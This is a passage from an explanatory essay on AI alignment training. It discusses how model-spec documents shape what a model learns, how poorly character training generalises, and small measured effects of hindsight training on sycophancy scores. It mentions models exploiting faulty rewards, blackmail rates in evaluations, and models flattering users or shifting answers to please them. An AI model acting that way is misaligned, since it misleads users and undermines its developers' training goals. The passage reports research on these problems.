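In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Two models given identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. This partly answers the objection that the same ratings fit many values, since the documents can make training favour one interpretation. It also gives whoever writes the documents great influence.

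### How far the principles carry over

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey said that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's assessment is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, whereas Kutasov and colleagues report controlled comparisons, but the two overlap more than they conflict. In the comparisons, too, training on examples that closely resembled the test generalised poorly, and even the better methods left a gap. Models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, which suggests that they had not fully adopted the character described in the documents. The experiments are better evidence about which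 kind of training to try, but most of them used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so Lindsey's more recent assessment is the better guide to how much confidence current models deserve.

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards. They write that developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution. If a company trains a model on documents that discourage flattery and then rewards it for users' clicks, the rewards will work against the earlier training.

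### Evidence on sycophancy itself

Blackmail rates do not measure whether an assistant flatters people. A lower sycophancy score in a newly released model also does not, by itself, show which change in training lowered it. Anthropic applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but it also improved other training data, environments and rewards. Attributing a lower score to any one of these changes requires comparing models that differ only in that change.

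In 2025, Liang and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two copies trained only on shopping conversations, one on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. They gave all three models a sycophancy test from the TrustLLM collection. The test measures how much a model's answers shift when the user expresses different preferences, so lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the copy trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the copy trained with hindsight 0.667.

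The differences are in the expected direction but very small. Hindsight had a clearer effect on TrustLLM's tests for made-up information, raising average accuracy from 0.44 to 0.50, while immediate feedback lowered it slightly to 0.43. Learning not to invent product features apparently made the model more accurate on other subjects, but did much less to stop it from adjusting its answers to please the user. The shopping conversations gave it little practice at resisting this, because the customers wanted a suitable product and had no mistaken opinion to defend.
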